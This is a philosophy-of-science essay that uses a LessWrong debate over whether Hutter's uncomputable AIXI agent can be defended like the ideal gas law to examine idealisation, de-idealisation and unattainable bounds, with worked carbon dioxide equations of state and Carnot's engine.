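# Idealised models in science and engineering, and whether formal models of agents must be physically realisable

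## The dispute over AIXI and the ideal gas law, and the terms it needs

An idealised model is a simplified representation of some part of the world that its users know to be partly false. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes, and economists with buyers who know every price. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas (R is a constant) as if the molecules took up no room and did not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but engineers use the equation every day. Philosophers of science have long asked what justifies this use.

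Computer scientists and philosophers build idealised models of agents too. An *agent* is anything that takes in information and chooses what to do in pursuit of a goal, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. A *percept* is a piece of information the agent receives from the environment, and an *action* is an output it sends back. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does next after every possible history of percepts and actions. A function is *computable* if a computer program could calculate it, given enough time and memory.

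The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an idealised agent called AIXI, which considers all computable environments, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it is not computable. Some defenders say this is no more of a problem than the absence of ideal gases is for an engineer. Critics answer that the definition omits facts that are important to any physical agent.

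### The exchange

Both positions appear in a short argument on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. In *Decision Theory*, a post of 31 October 2018 in their series "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant argued that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about has trouble working out what would happen if it acted differently. In one of their examples, a program that reasons by proof about its own behaviour must choose between $5 and $10. It can end up taking the $5 because it arrives at absurd predictions about what would happen if it took the $10. They contrasted this kind of agent, an *embedded agent*, with AIXI, whose definition separates the agent from its environment and allows only actions and percepts to pass between them. This assumed separation is the *dualistic boundary*, which some writers call Cartesian.

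Abe Dillon, a commenter, objected, probably in 2019, that an agent must control something to be an agent, so any theory has to say what the agent controls: "At some point, the I/O channels must be well defined." A processor has a definite number of pins, and a human being has a definite number of motor neurons. Dillon also did not see why placing the agent inside the environment should change much, since Microsoft Paint works the same way whether Windows runs alone or in a virtual machine under Linux.

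A second commenter, dxu, replied that physics contains no inputs or outputs. A computer's channels are ordinary arrangements of matter and energy, which other matter can disrupt. A machine built to AIXI's definition would therefore not protect its hardware, because under none of its hypotheses would destroying that hardware end its own existence. It would ignore the heat its circuits give off, even if that heat leaked information, and it could not consider that a rival might inspect its circuits to learn what it was thinking.

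Dillon answered that channels plainly exist, since the two of them were using some to argue, and that ant pheromones and smoke signals also carry information. Dillon added that "agent" is a concept that applies above the level of particles, and that an agent that tried to model every way it might malfunction would also have to model malfunctions in that modelling, and so on without end. The main point was that AIXI is "a purely mathematical formalization, not a physical implementation". Dillon also cited the ideal gas law, which engineers use to solve real problems even though no real gas follows it, and challenged dxu to correct the engineers.

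dxu's argument that channels are absent from fundamental physics is weak. Pressure and temperature are also absent from the laws of motion of a single molecule, yet a boiler still has pressure. A stronger argument is that the world can always affect a machine by routes other than its official channels. In Dillon's own example of a virtual machine, a fault in the host computer can corrupt the memory that holds Paint and change the picture although nobody has touched the mouse. The regress argument also has a gap. It shows that no agent can model all of its own failures, but an agent can still model a few likely ones, as a cyclist does by putting on a helmet.

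Despite the sarcasm, Dillon and dxu agree on much. Dillon conceded that AIXI has fundamental problems and suits only contexts in which agent and environment are independent, but added that for some problems this is "a decent approximation". dxu granted that AIXI does its job admirably wherever the two separate cleanly, and wrote that "abstractions are useful for their intended purpose, nothing more". They disagree about where AIXI's limits lie. Dillon thinks the separation holds well enough for a useful class of problems, and that AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can be used where it does not, though dxu denies that AIXI-tl can model itself. dxu thinks AIXI's problems arise with nearly any agent in the real world, because real agents have hardware to protect.

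They also disagree about how much the omitted facts matter. Dillon pointed out that a human head gives off about 30 watts and that nobody plans around it. dxu accepted this for humans, but not for powerful machines that interact with one another, because one of them might deduce a lot from stray heat. If dxu is right, the error in the separation assumption depends partly on who else is present and how closely they observe. Neither commenter estimated how often the assumption causes errors or how large those errors are. Engineers have such estimates for the gas law, and much of their confidence in it comes from them.

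### Models, targets, and what a modeller leaves out

A model's *target system* is the real thing that people use the model to reason about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which has the same shape as its target, the full-size car, but is made of a different material. Even a faithful model's results may need converting before they apply to the target. A ship need not meet a hundred times the water resistance of its 1:100 model, so engineers have to study the case closely to find how the two resistances relate.

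The gas law's target is whatever gas is in the cylinder, but AIXI's target is harder to identify. Dillon described AIXI as a tool for understanding intelligence and dxu described it as an attempt to describe an extremely powerful agent, which may be different targets. A model can also lack a definite target at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such models exploratory, meaning that scientists use them as starting points to modify and refine. *Embedded Agency* (2019), the paper version of Demski and Garrabrant's series, gives AIXI a similar role. It calls AIXI "a bit of a foil" but also an inspiration, because researchers feel that they understand how an AIXI-like agent works and would like to understand embedded agents equally well. AIXI can therefore be useful even to its critics without accurately describing any real agent.

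Dillon and dxu both call AIXI an abstraction, a word philosophers often use more narrowly. On one common account, an *abstraction* leaves a feature out without saying anything false about it, whereas an *idealisation* is a deliberate falsehood. For example, a model that gives each planet's position at each moment, and nothing about its colour or chemistry, is an abstraction, and everything in it may be true. If the modeller also treats the planets as perfect spheres with their mass spread evenly around the centre, which real planets are not, the model contains an idealisation. Nancy Cartwright and some other philosophers also count it as abstraction when a modeller neglects a factor that has causal effects, even though the resulting description is false.

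AIXI's definition leaves out circuits and a power supply, which looks like abstraction. The dualistic boundary is a stronger assumption. It says that only percepts pass from the environment to the agent, which is false of a machine standing in a room. The boundary is therefore an idealisation when somebody applies AIXI to such a machine, and that person needs to explain why the false assumption does no harm. Dillon's defence, "It is an abstraction by design", does not explain this.

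### Approximation and idealisation

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, draws another distinction, which turns on what a description refers to. An *approximation*, in his usage, is an inexact description of the target system itself. An idealisation, in this narrower sense, is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the distinction with a pendulum on a wall. Somebody who says that it takes roughly two seconds to swing there and back has given an approximation. Somebody who imagines a bob with all its mass at one point, on a string with no mass, and works out the period of that, has brought in a second pendulum and is using an idealisation. (For a string one metre long and small swings, the imaginary pendulum takes 2.0 seconds.)

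Norton's own example shows how an approximation can become an idealisation. A body of unit mass falls from rest through a medium that resists it weakly, with friction coefficient k. Its speed after time t is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Early in the fall the first term alone, v = gt, is nearly right. So far this is an approximation, and the only body in the story is the one that is falling. Now imagine another body of the same mass falling in a vacuum. For that body v = gt is exact, and by reasoning about it we have "promoted" the approximation to an idealisation.

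If k is 0.01 per second, the simple formula gives a speed that is about 0.5 per cent too high after one second and 58 per cent too high after a hundred seconds. The formula's *domain of validity* is the set of conditions under which its error stays small enough for a stated purpose. It includes the first case for most purposes and the second for almost none. Norton sets no general threshold, and an error of 10 per cent may be acceptable in one context but too large in another.

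Promotion does not always succeed. A colony of bacteria grows roughly as n(t) = n(0)e^(kt). This is never quite exact, because a count of bacteria must be a whole number, but the fractional error shrinks as the colony grows. The law is a sound approximation for large colonies, but it does not describe the growth of an infinite one, because the equation then reduces to "infinity = infinity", which gives no growth rate.

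AIXI is a second system in Norton's sense, a fictitious agent that people use to reason about real or possible ones. Whether it works as an idealisation depends on which of its properties they rely on. Norton observes that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when we study how blocks stack, but perhaps not when we study how they float. By the same reasoning, AIXI might stand in reasonably well for a program that plays chess through a fixed interface, where no legal move can cut the power, but it would be a poor stand-in for a robot that can damage its own computer.

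### Weisberg's three kinds

Science seems to have made a great deal of progress either thanks to idealisations or despite them, as Mäki (2020) puts it, and philosophers remain puzzled about which. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) found little sign of convergence in thirty years of writing on the subject, and proposed that several different practices share the name. *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, 2014) restated the proposal, identifying the practices as Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealisation, each with its own justification.

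*Galilean* idealisation makes a hard problem tractable. A physicist treats the ice on a rink as frictionless to simplify the calculation, and can put a friction term back to get a more accurate answer. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* summarises Ernan McMullin's 1985 account, which says that scientists may use such falsehoods as long as they can, at least in principle, replace them as science progresses.

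*Minimalist* idealisation keeps the factors that make a difference to the thing under study and distorts or drops the rest. Its justification is that this gives a better explanation, so more computing power would be no reason to put the dropped factors back. Biologists, for example, explain some traits with models in which natural selection produces the best available design. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes one view on which these models explain if they get the role of selection right and distort only factors that are irrelevant to the outcome, such as genetic drift or migration.

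In *multiple-models* idealisation, scientists build several models of the same target that contradict one another, and keep them all. The justification is that no single model offers everything they want, since making a model more precise may make it less general or less simple. Walmsley criticises Weisberg's scheme in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, arguing that Weisberg defines the minimalist kind too minimally and that the multiple-models kind misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important current practice of working with many models together.

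The scheme still helps with the AIXI dispute because it shows that AIXI involves two large falsehoods, unlimited computing power and the dualistic boundary, which may need separate justifications. Dillon's appeal to AIXI-tl was Galilean in form, since it defended the unrealistic model by pointing to a more realistic version. But limiting computing time removes only the first falsehood, and dxu's complaint was that AIXI-tl left the boundary in place. A minimalist defence of the boundary would have to show that it makes no difference to whatever AIXI is supposed to explain. That seems plausible for some questions, such as how an agent should learn from a stream of data, but implausible for the question of how an agent should protect itself.

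*De-idealisation* means checking an idealised model by relating it to a more realistic model or to measurements. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice have argued that some distortions are ineliminable, meaning that they can't be removed without dismantling the whole model. If justifying a model required removing all its distortions, models like these could not be justified. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply that the standard account of de-idealisation has itself become too idealised. Drawing on examples from physics, they relax the demand for closeness to more realistic theories and identify at least three kinds of checking procedure. On a view like theirs, a defender of AIXI can use it without a finished theory of embedded agents, but still needs some way to check it, and an analogy with gases does not provide one.

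### Five jobs for a formal model

Whether a false assumption does harm also depends on what the model is for. The most familiar use is to *predict*, where the test is agreement with measurement. The user needs to know how large the error is and where it grows, but false assumptions don't count against the model if its predictions are accurate enough.

A model can fit the data without *explaining* the effect, because it may not represent anything that produces it. The usual test of explanation is whether the model is right about the factors that make a difference to the effect. Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood an explanation can contain. Some accept only harmless or controllable idealisations. *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* (2022) rejects this restriction as an untenable half-measure and defends the explanatory power of other idealisations.

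Other models *set a bound*. A theorem may put a ceiling on the efficiency of every engine of a certain type, and the theorem is not wrong just because all actual engines fall short of that ceiling. But the premises of the proof must hold for every machine the bound is supposed to cover, because a machine for which they fail might exceed it.

A formal model can also *define a concept*. The standard definition of "computable" refers to a machine with unlimited memory, and nobody rejects the definition because the machine does not exist. A definition has to classify the clear cases correctly and be precise enough to use in proofs.

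Lastly, a model can *state a norm*, as a theory of rational choice does when economists or philosophers use it to tell people how they ought to choose. Evidence that people choose otherwise does not refute such a model. It is open to objection if nobody in the chooser's position could follow it, or if people who follow it as far as they can do worse than they would with a less demanding rule.

The gas-law comparison mixes these jobs. Engineers trust the gas law because it predicts well. Dillon presented AIXI as a mathematical tool for understanding intelligence, which is closer to explaining or defining. A definition doesn't need a record of successful prediction, and it can't borrow one from another field. dxu's objections also concern several jobs. The points about hardware and stray heat count against AIXI as a forecast of what a machine built on its plan would do, and as a norm for such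 a machine. They don't count against AIXI as a ceiling on performance in tasks where agent and environment really are separate. dxu also said that indifference to one's own destruction is not what most people mean by intelligence. This is the right kind of criticism to make of AIXI as a definition, because a definition can be faulted for getting a clear case wrong.

### Two senses of "realisable"

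The word "realisable" can also cause confusion in arguments about AIXI because it has two meanings. Something is *physically realisable* if people could build it and run it under the laws of physics with finite resources. Learning theorists call a learner "realizable" if its set of hypotheses contains the true environment, and a clearer term for that is *well-specified*.

An agent can be physically realisable without being well-specified, or the reverse. A program running on a laptop is physically realisable, but suppose its only hypotheses about a coin are that it is fair and that it has two heads. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the program is not well-specified and will never learn the coin's true bias, however many tosses it observes. AIXI in a computable environment is well-specified, because the true environment is among its hypotheses, but nobody can build it. In a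 world that contains AIXI itself, AIXI is not well-specified either, because a world with an uncomputable agent in it is not a computable environment.

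## The ideal gas law: a false equation whose errors are known

Engineers trust the ideal gas law because they know how it goes wrong. They can identify the assumptions in its derivation that are false of real gases, correct for them, and compare the results with measurements. Anyone who defends another idealised model by comparing it with the gas law is claiming that the model's errors are understood in a similar way.

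### The derivation

Kinetic theory explains the pressure of a gas as the effect of molecules hitting the walls of its container. Picture a cubic box with sides of length L, holding N molecules of mass m. One molecule approaches a wall, and u is its speed in the direction straight towards that wall. It bounces off as fast as it arrived, so its momentum changes by 2mu. It then crosses to the opposite wall and comes back, a distance of 2L, and so hits the first wall once every 2L/u seconds. Its average force on the wall is the change in momentum divided by the time between hits:

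2mu ÷ (2L/u) = mu²/L

The derivation relies on two false assumptions. The first is that molecules take up no room, so each can move along the whole length of the box. Because real molecules do take up room, each has less space to cross and hits the wall more often, which makes the real pressure higher. The second is that molecules don't attract one another, so each travels at a steady speed. A real molecule about to hit the wall has almost all its neighbours behind it, and their pull slows it down, which makes the real pressure lower.

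Adding up the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives the pressure:

p = Nm⟨u²⟩/V

Here V is the volume L³, and the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules. The molecules move equally in all three directions, so ⟨u²⟩ is a third of the average squared speed ⟨s²⟩, and pV = Nm⟨s²⟩/3. A molecule's average kinetic energy, m⟨s²⟩/2, equals 3kT/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, so pV = NkT. In classical physics this link between temperature and kinetic energy holds whether or not the molecules attract one another, so using it adds no new false assumption. Counting the molecules in moles gives pV = nRT.

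The derivation also assumes that the molecules never collide. This is far from true, since a molecule in carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure has several billion collisions a second, but it causes very little error. Collisions conserve momentum and energy, and at equilibrium they knock as many molecules onto any given path as off it. They affect the pressure only through the size and attraction of the molecules, which the other two assumptions already cover.

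### Correcting the law

In his doctoral thesis of 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected the two assumptions that do matter. His equation is

(p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b is the volume excluded by a mole of molecules, so V − nb is the space left for them to move in. The constant a measures the strength of the attraction between molecules. The attraction term, a(n/V)², depends on the square of the density because a denser gas has both more molecules near the wall and more neighbours pulling each of them back. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.6 bar L²/mol² and b is about 0.043 L/mol.

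The *virial expansion* is a more general correction. It starts from the *compressibility factor*, Z = pV/nRT, which is exactly 1 for an ideal gas, and expresses it as a series in the density. With v for the volume per mole,

Z = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

B depends on how molecules interact in pairs, C on how they interact in threes, and so on. All the coefficients vary with the gas and the temperature. Expanding van der Waals's equation in the same way gives B = b − a/RT and C = b². As the gas gets thinner, v grows and every term after the 1 shrinks towards zero, so the equation approaches the ideal gas law.

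In this limit, the effect of a and b on the pressure goes to zero. Luo and Chua describe a and b themselves as going to zero, but for a particular gas they stay fixed, since molecules of carbon dioxide, for example, keep their size and their attraction however thin the gas is. Unlike some limits in physics, this one is smooth. In a thin gas, halving the density roughly halves the percentage error, so an engineer who knows the error at one low pressure can estimate it at another.

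### One mole of carbon dioxide

For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 300 K (27 °C) in 24.6 litres, the ideal law gives a pressure of 1.014 bar and van der Waals's equation gives 1.010 bar, a difference of 0.4 per cent. The ideal law's two omissions partly cancel, because the room the molecules take up raises the pressure by about 0.2 per cent and their attraction to each other lowers it by about 0.6 per cent.

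In *A New Equation of State for Carbon Dioxide Covering the Fluid Region*, Span and Wagner (1996) reviewed the measurements of carbon dioxide and fitted an equation to the best of them. They estimate that the equation gives densities to within 0.03 to 0.05 per cent at pressures up to 300 bar and temperatures up to 250 °C, the range that matters most to industry. Their tables give a pressure of about 1.009 bar for this gas. The ideal gas law's prediction is therefore 0.5 per cent too high, and that of van der Waals's equation is less than 0.1 per cent too high.

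In half a litre, the ideal law gives 49.9 bar and van der Waals's equation gives 40.1 bar. The molecules' size alone would raise the pressure to 54.5 bar, but their attraction lowers it by 14.4 bar. How much this difference matters depends on what an engineer is calculating. Using the ideal law to choose the thickness of a cylinder wall would err on the safe side, because the law overestimates the pressure. But an engineer who read 40 bar on the gauge and used the law to calculate how much gas was in the cylinder would get 0.8 moles, a fifth less than the true amount.

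In a tenth of a litre the ideal law gives 249 bar, but the true pressure is about 67 bar, because some of the carbon dioxide has condensed. At 300 K, in Span and Wagner's tables, liquid at 679 grams per litre and vapour at 269 grams per litre exist side by side at 67.1 bar. Forty-four grams in a tenth of a litre is 440 grams per litre, which lies between the two, so the vessel must hold both. About 64 per cent of the mass is liquid. Changing the volume changes this proportion but not the pressure, which stays at 67 bar all the way from 0.16 litres down to 0.065. The ideal law cannot represent this, since it makes the pressure rise whenever the volume falls at a fixed temperature. (For the same reason, suppliers measure the contents of a carbon dioxide cylinder by weighing it and not by reading the gauge.)

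Van der Waals's equation gives 75 bar for the tenth of a litre. This is much closer, but it is the difference between 435 and 360, so a 1 per cent error in a would move it by almost 4 bar. Stopping the virial expansion after the B term works well in a thin gas, but at this density, with B taken from van der Waals, it gives about −4 bar, which makes no sense for a gas.

### Deciding when to stop using the law

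Engineers keep track of the error with the compressibility factor. If Z is 0.98, the ideal law overstates the pressure by about 2 per cent, and the engineer can decide whether that is acceptable. The densities in Span and Wagner's tables give the following errors for carbon dioxide, as the percentage by which the ideal law overstates the pressure:

| Temperature | At 1 bar | At 2 bar | At 5 bar |
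|---|---|---|---|
| 250 K | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 300 K | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 400 K | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 600 K | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Someone who can accept an error of 1 per cent can use the law up to about 2 bar at 300 K and just over 5 bar at 400 K. Someone who needs to be within 0.1 per cent cannot use it at 300 K even at 1 bar. Once the user has chosen a tolerance, the conditions under which the law meets it are a matter of fact.

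The error keeps changing above 600 K. At 5 bar it is about 0.02 per cent at 700 K, too small to tell from zero, and at 1100 K the law *understates* the pressure by 0.1 per cent. Attraction has less effect on faster molecules, but they still take up room. Somewhere near 700 K, at what physicists call the Boyle temperature, the two effects cancel, and the ideal law is almost exact for a moderately thin gas even though both of its main assumptions are false. (Van der Waals's equation, though the better model, gives a Boyle temperature that is much too high, about 1,015 K with the constants above.) So the accuracy of a model's results does not show that its assumptions are accurate, or even that each assumption causes little error on its own.

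Engineers who have no detailed tables for a gas can estimate Z from a single chart that serves many gases, with some loss of accuracy. Gases begin to deviate from the ideal law under very different conditions, but they deviate in roughly the same way if we divide their temperature and pressure by the values at the *critical point*, beyond which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. At 300 K, carbon dioxide is just below its critical temperature of 304 K and nitrogen is far above its own of 126 K, so nitrogen stays nearly ideal at pressures where carbon dioxide does not.

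For accurate work, engineers use tables or software based on equations like Span and Wagner's, which covers temperatures up to 1100 K and pressures up to 8,000 bar. The equation gives a single energy function, from which the other thermodynamic properties follow, by adding a "residual" part to an ideal-gas part. The more accurate model thus still uses the ideal gas as its baseline. Outside this range, Span and Wagner expect their equation to give reasonable values for basic properties such as pressure, but they advise against using it to calculate the speed of sound or heat capacities.

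Physicists are still replacing these equations. Lemmon, Harvey and Hellmann (2026) present a new one in *Alternative Fundamental Equation of State for Fluid Carbon Dioxide*. It is valid up to 2000 K and 10,000 bar, according to the *Fluid file containing parameters for the thermophysical properties of carbon dioxide* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It runs 1.5 to 2 times faster than Span and Wagner's equation in REFPROP, NIST's program for calculating fluid properties. Speed matters because a simulation may need these properties millions of times, which is also why someone with an excellent equation available may still choose the ideal law.

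### Cartwright, McMullin and Strevens

Philosophers disagree about why such falsehoods are acceptable, especially in explanations. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1983 that the laws physicists use to explain things are, taken literally, false of real things. On her view, a law's success in explaining things is no sign that it is true. The ideal gas law seems to fit this view well. It is exactly true only of a gas that does not exist, yet physicists use it to explain why a tyre's pressure rises on a hot day.

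Ernan McMullin's 1985 account of Galilean idealisation was partly a reply to Cartwright. To show how scientists can add missing detail back to a model, he used Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which treats the nucleus as infinitely heavy and ignores relativity. The model still gave a value correct to three figures for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of the light hydrogen emits. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity, and the improved model also predicted small splittings in those wavelengths that Bohr's had not. McMullin thought that when corrections guided by theory work, the original model must have had something right about the structure of the real thing.

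Van der Waals's equation is a nearly perfect example of what McMullin had in mind. The derivation identifies two false assumptions, and the equation has a constant to correct each one. Span and Wagner, by contrast, used an optimisation procedure to choose their equation's mathematical form from a bank of candidate terms, according to how well the terms fitted the data. Most of the terms do not stand for any particular fact about molecules. The first correction to the ideal law put physical detail back in, but the later ones, which reduced the error to a few hundredths of a per cent, relied heavily on curve fitting. McMullin was suspicious of corrections that have no theoretical justification, however well they predict. If he is right to be suspicious, his account explains why we may trust the ideal law in a thin gas, but not why engineers trust their best tables.

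In 2002, Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober proposed a simpler test, which Collin Rice discusses in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. An idealisation is harmless if correcting it would not change the predicted value much. By this test, the ideal gas law's assumptions are harmless when the gas occupies 24.6 litres but harmful when it occupies half a litre.

Michael Strevens went further and argued that an idealisation can improve an explanation by flagging a factor that makes no difference. By his criterion, a factor makes no difference if the effect still follows when the factor is removed from a correct account of the causes. Weisberg illustrated the idea with Boyle's law, according to which the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. Thin gases behave as if their molecules never collided, so a physicist who explains the law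 by assuming that there are no collisions is in effect telling the reader that collisions are irrelevant to it.

This works well for collisions, but molecular size and attraction are harder cases, because they change the pressure slightly even in 24.6 litres. Strevens could answer that we want to explain the rough proportionality, not the pressure to the third decimal place. That seems fair, but it means that whether a factor makes a difference depends on how precisely we describe the effect. A physicist who wants to explain why the half-litre vessel is at 40 bar and not 50 has to include both size and attraction.

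### Objections to adding the detail back

McMullin's critics say that scientists often cannot put the detail back, or do not try. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argued in 2019 that scientists often start with a simple model and complicate it, whereas philosophers imagine them starting with the full complexity of the world, removing parts of it to get a model, and being able to put those parts back later. The history of the gas law supports Knuuttila and Morgan. Nobody obtained it by starting with van der Waals's equation and setting a and b to zero. As Luo and Chua note, physicists learned what the ideal law had been assuming through the discovery of these two parameters. But this does not affect the justification, because a correction made decades after a law can still show where the law was reliable all along.

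Angela Potochnik objected in 2017 that idealisations are "rampant and unchecked". She argues that scientists put little effort into eliminating them or even controlling their influence, and that some are permanent because they help people represent the causes that matter most, or because human minds and computers have limits. She is right that the ideal gas law is permanent, since nobody plans to retire it. But the claim that it is unchecked is hard to reconcile with the history of research on carbon dioxide. Span and Wagner drew on decades of measurements by other laboratories for their 88-page article. Her criticism may be truer of sciences that have no instrument comparable to a pressure gauge.

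Rice holds that some distortions cannot be removed from a model. He rejects what he calls the standard view, that we can divide a model into an accurate part that explains and a harmless false part. One of his examples in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* is a lattice gas, a model of a fluid that consists of points on a hexagonal grid. Each point moves in one of six directions, and when points meet with no net momentum they turn through 60 degrees. Real fluids are nothing like this, but with enough points the model reproduces many of their large-scale patterns of flow, even though it has no obvious accurate part to separate out.

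Another of his examples concerns eiders, sea ducks that dive for mussels in the Arctic winter. They dive most at the beginning and end of the foraging period, when the currents are strong and diving brings the least energy. Heath and colleagues explained this in 2010 with a model that splits a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps. In each step a duck can rest on the water, dive, or climb onto the ice, and the model finds the schedule that gains the most energy overall. When the model included the time and energy that digestion takes, it matched the ducks' behaviour better than simpler models did. But to conclude that evolution would produce the best schedule, biologists who use such models typically assume an infinite population, offspring exactly like their parents, and selection pressures that never change. These assumptions distort natural selection, the process that is supposed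 to explain the behaviour.

Rice's examples show that a model cannot always be divided neatly into parts, but he may overstate how much the parts depend on one another. A biologist can simulate a large finite population with imperfect inheritance and see whether the same schedule still does best. His argument also does not affect the gas law, because a and b correct separate assumptions and we can work out what each contributes. This makes the gas law an unusually easy case, and a poor guide to what defenders of other models can do.

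In *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, Andrew Wayne raises a problem even for easy cases. Galileo's pendulum is a standard example of an idealisation that physicists can correct. If air resistance is proportional to speed, they can add it to the equation of motion and solve exactly. For a real pendulum, part of the resistance is proportional to the square of the speed, and the usual approximations then fail over long times. Physicists have methods that work, but Wayne argues that these rely on an extra assumption, taken from observation, that the swing changes only slowly. The objection is not very strong, because mathematicians have proved bounds on the error of such methods from the equation of motion alone, and a computer can solve the equation step by step without the assumption.

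### Luo and Chua's three checks

Luo and Chua concede much of this. If de-idealisation means working back to a complete description of the target, nobody ever achieves it, because nobody has such a description. Physicists in the 1920s could not have justified Bohr's model by that standard, since they knew nothing about the inside of a proton. Luo and Chua instead ask for evidence that the model is close, in the respects that matter for its use, to a more realistic model, which may itself contain idealisations.

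Their first kind of check, *intra-model* de-idealisation, compares models that differ only in the values of some parameters. Van der Waals's equation is the standard example. Setting its parameters a and b to zero gives the ideal law, realistic values give a better model, and the mathematics shows when the two agree. The equation still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but that doesn't matter because it is more accurate than the ideal law and predicts that gases condense.

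The second kind, *inter-model* de-idealisation, compares models that no adjustable parameter connects. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the singularity at the centre. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions, without assuming symmetry. Their theorems required "trapped surfaces", from which even outgoing light converges, and in 2009 Demetrios Christodoulou published work showing how these surfaces can form. In the early models, the curvature of space and time grows without limit at the singularity, whereas a singularity in the theorems means that the path of a particle or a light ray comes to an end. Luo and Chua think the two concepts are continuous enough for the later result to support the earlier model.

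They also allow comparisons between different fields. Physicists can define the energy of a gravitational wave cleanly only in an idealised universe that is flat at infinity. Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli defended the idea in 2024 by comparing these waves with electromagnetic waves, which everyone agrees carry energy. The two have similar equations, and physicists relax the idealisation for each in similar ways. Luo and Chua stress that such comparisons need a reason to think the two things are physically similar, as well as similar equations, and they admit that people can dispute the physical similarity even for gravitational waves.

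The third kind is *measurement* de-idealisation. Scientists refine a model repeatedly and check whether its predictions move closer to a growing body of measurements. They study the *residuals*, the differences that remain, for patterns that suggest what the model leaves out. For example, an early calculation from Newton's law of gravitation gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut carried the same calculation one step further and accounted for the rest. The ideal gas law's errors also follow a pattern. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, they are 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5 per cent at 1, 2 and 5 bar, almost exactly in proportion to the pressure, as the first correction term of the virial expansion predicts.

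Some of these checks provide stronger support than others. Intra-model and measurement checks can quantify the error, whereas an inter-model check can show that a feature such as a singularity is not an artefact, but usually not how far the model's predictions are from the truth. Some of the measurement cases are also weaker than they sound. Luo and Chua cite the Ising model, a grid of up-and-down arrows that physicists use to study gases near the critical point. It predicted 5.2 for a quantity measured at about 4.2, which was only slightly closer than the 3 predicted by older rival models. The better evidence for the Ising model is that later refinements and experiments brought prediction and measurement closer together, whereas Bohr's model stayed inaccurate after repeated repairs and physicists gave it up.

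### What the gas law's licence consists of

Engineers are justified in using the ideal gas law because they know the size of its error, the conditions under which that error stays small, and what to use instead when it does not. Measurements alone would tell them only about the pressures that had been tested, but theory gives them a reason to trust the values in between. This justification covers only particular uses of the law. Engineers can use it for a mole of carbon dioxide in 24.6 litres, but not for the same mole in a tenth of a litre.

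The ideal gas law also carries over from one gas to another. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, contrasts the ideal gas with the harmonic oscillator, which physicists apply to anything from springs to electrical circuits because the equations have the same form. The ideal gas model depends more on physical similarity. Nitrogen and carbon dioxide both consist of small molecules that are far apart most of the time, so an engineer who has checked the law for one has some reason to expect it to work for the other.

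There is no such likeness between a gas and an agent. Even Luo and Chua's most permissive check, which lets a model in one field be supported by a model in another, requires similar equations and a physical reason for the similarity. Dillon compares AIXI with the gas law but offers neither. AIXI's defenders would have to study agents to find its errors, the conditions under which it applies, and more realistic successors.

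## Heat engines and noisy channels: limits that no machine reaches

An engineer can defend the ideal gas law by showing that its errors are small. That defence doesn't work for Carnot's reversible engine, another idealised model, because real engines fall well short of its efficiency. A power station that came very close to it would be useless because it would generate almost no electricity. Physicists keep the model because they can prove that no engine working between the same two temperatures is more efficient. Claude Shannon's theory of communication contains a similar limit on how fast people can send messages through noise. Both are *unattainable bounds*, proven limits on the performance of every real system of a certain type that none of those systems reaches.

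### Carnot's bound

A *heat engine* takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest into something cold. Its *efficiency* is the work it delivers divided by the heat it takes in. A *reservoir* is a body so large that its temperature stays the same when heat flows in or out. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how efficient an engine working between two reservoirs could be.

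Textbooks usually present Carnot's engine as an ideal gas in a cylinder with a frictionless piston. Suppose the reservoirs are at 600 K and 300 K. The gas first touches the hot reservoir and expands slowly, absorbing heat and pushing the piston. It then expands further while insulated from both reservoirs, and cools to 300 K. Next the gas touches the cold reservoir and gives up heat as the piston slowly compresses it. Finally the piston compresses the insulated gas until it is back at 600 K. The hot gas does more work on the piston than the piston does on the cool gas, and the difference is the engine's output. If the gas always has the same temperature as the reservoir it touches, every step can also run backwards. The engine then becomes a heat pump, which uses work to move heat from the cold reservoir to the hot one.

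The gas law gives the efficiency. An ideal gas that expands slowly at temperature T absorbs heat in proportion to T, and the gas expands and contracts by the same factor at both temperatures. The heat discharged is therefore to the heat absorbed as the cold temperature T_C is to the hot temperature T_H, and the efficiency is

η_C = 1 − T_C/T_H

A heat engine running between reservoirs at 600 K and 300 K can convert at most 50 per cent of the heat it absorbs into work. At that limit, an engine that absorbs 100 joules delivers 50 joules of work and discharges the other 50 as heat.

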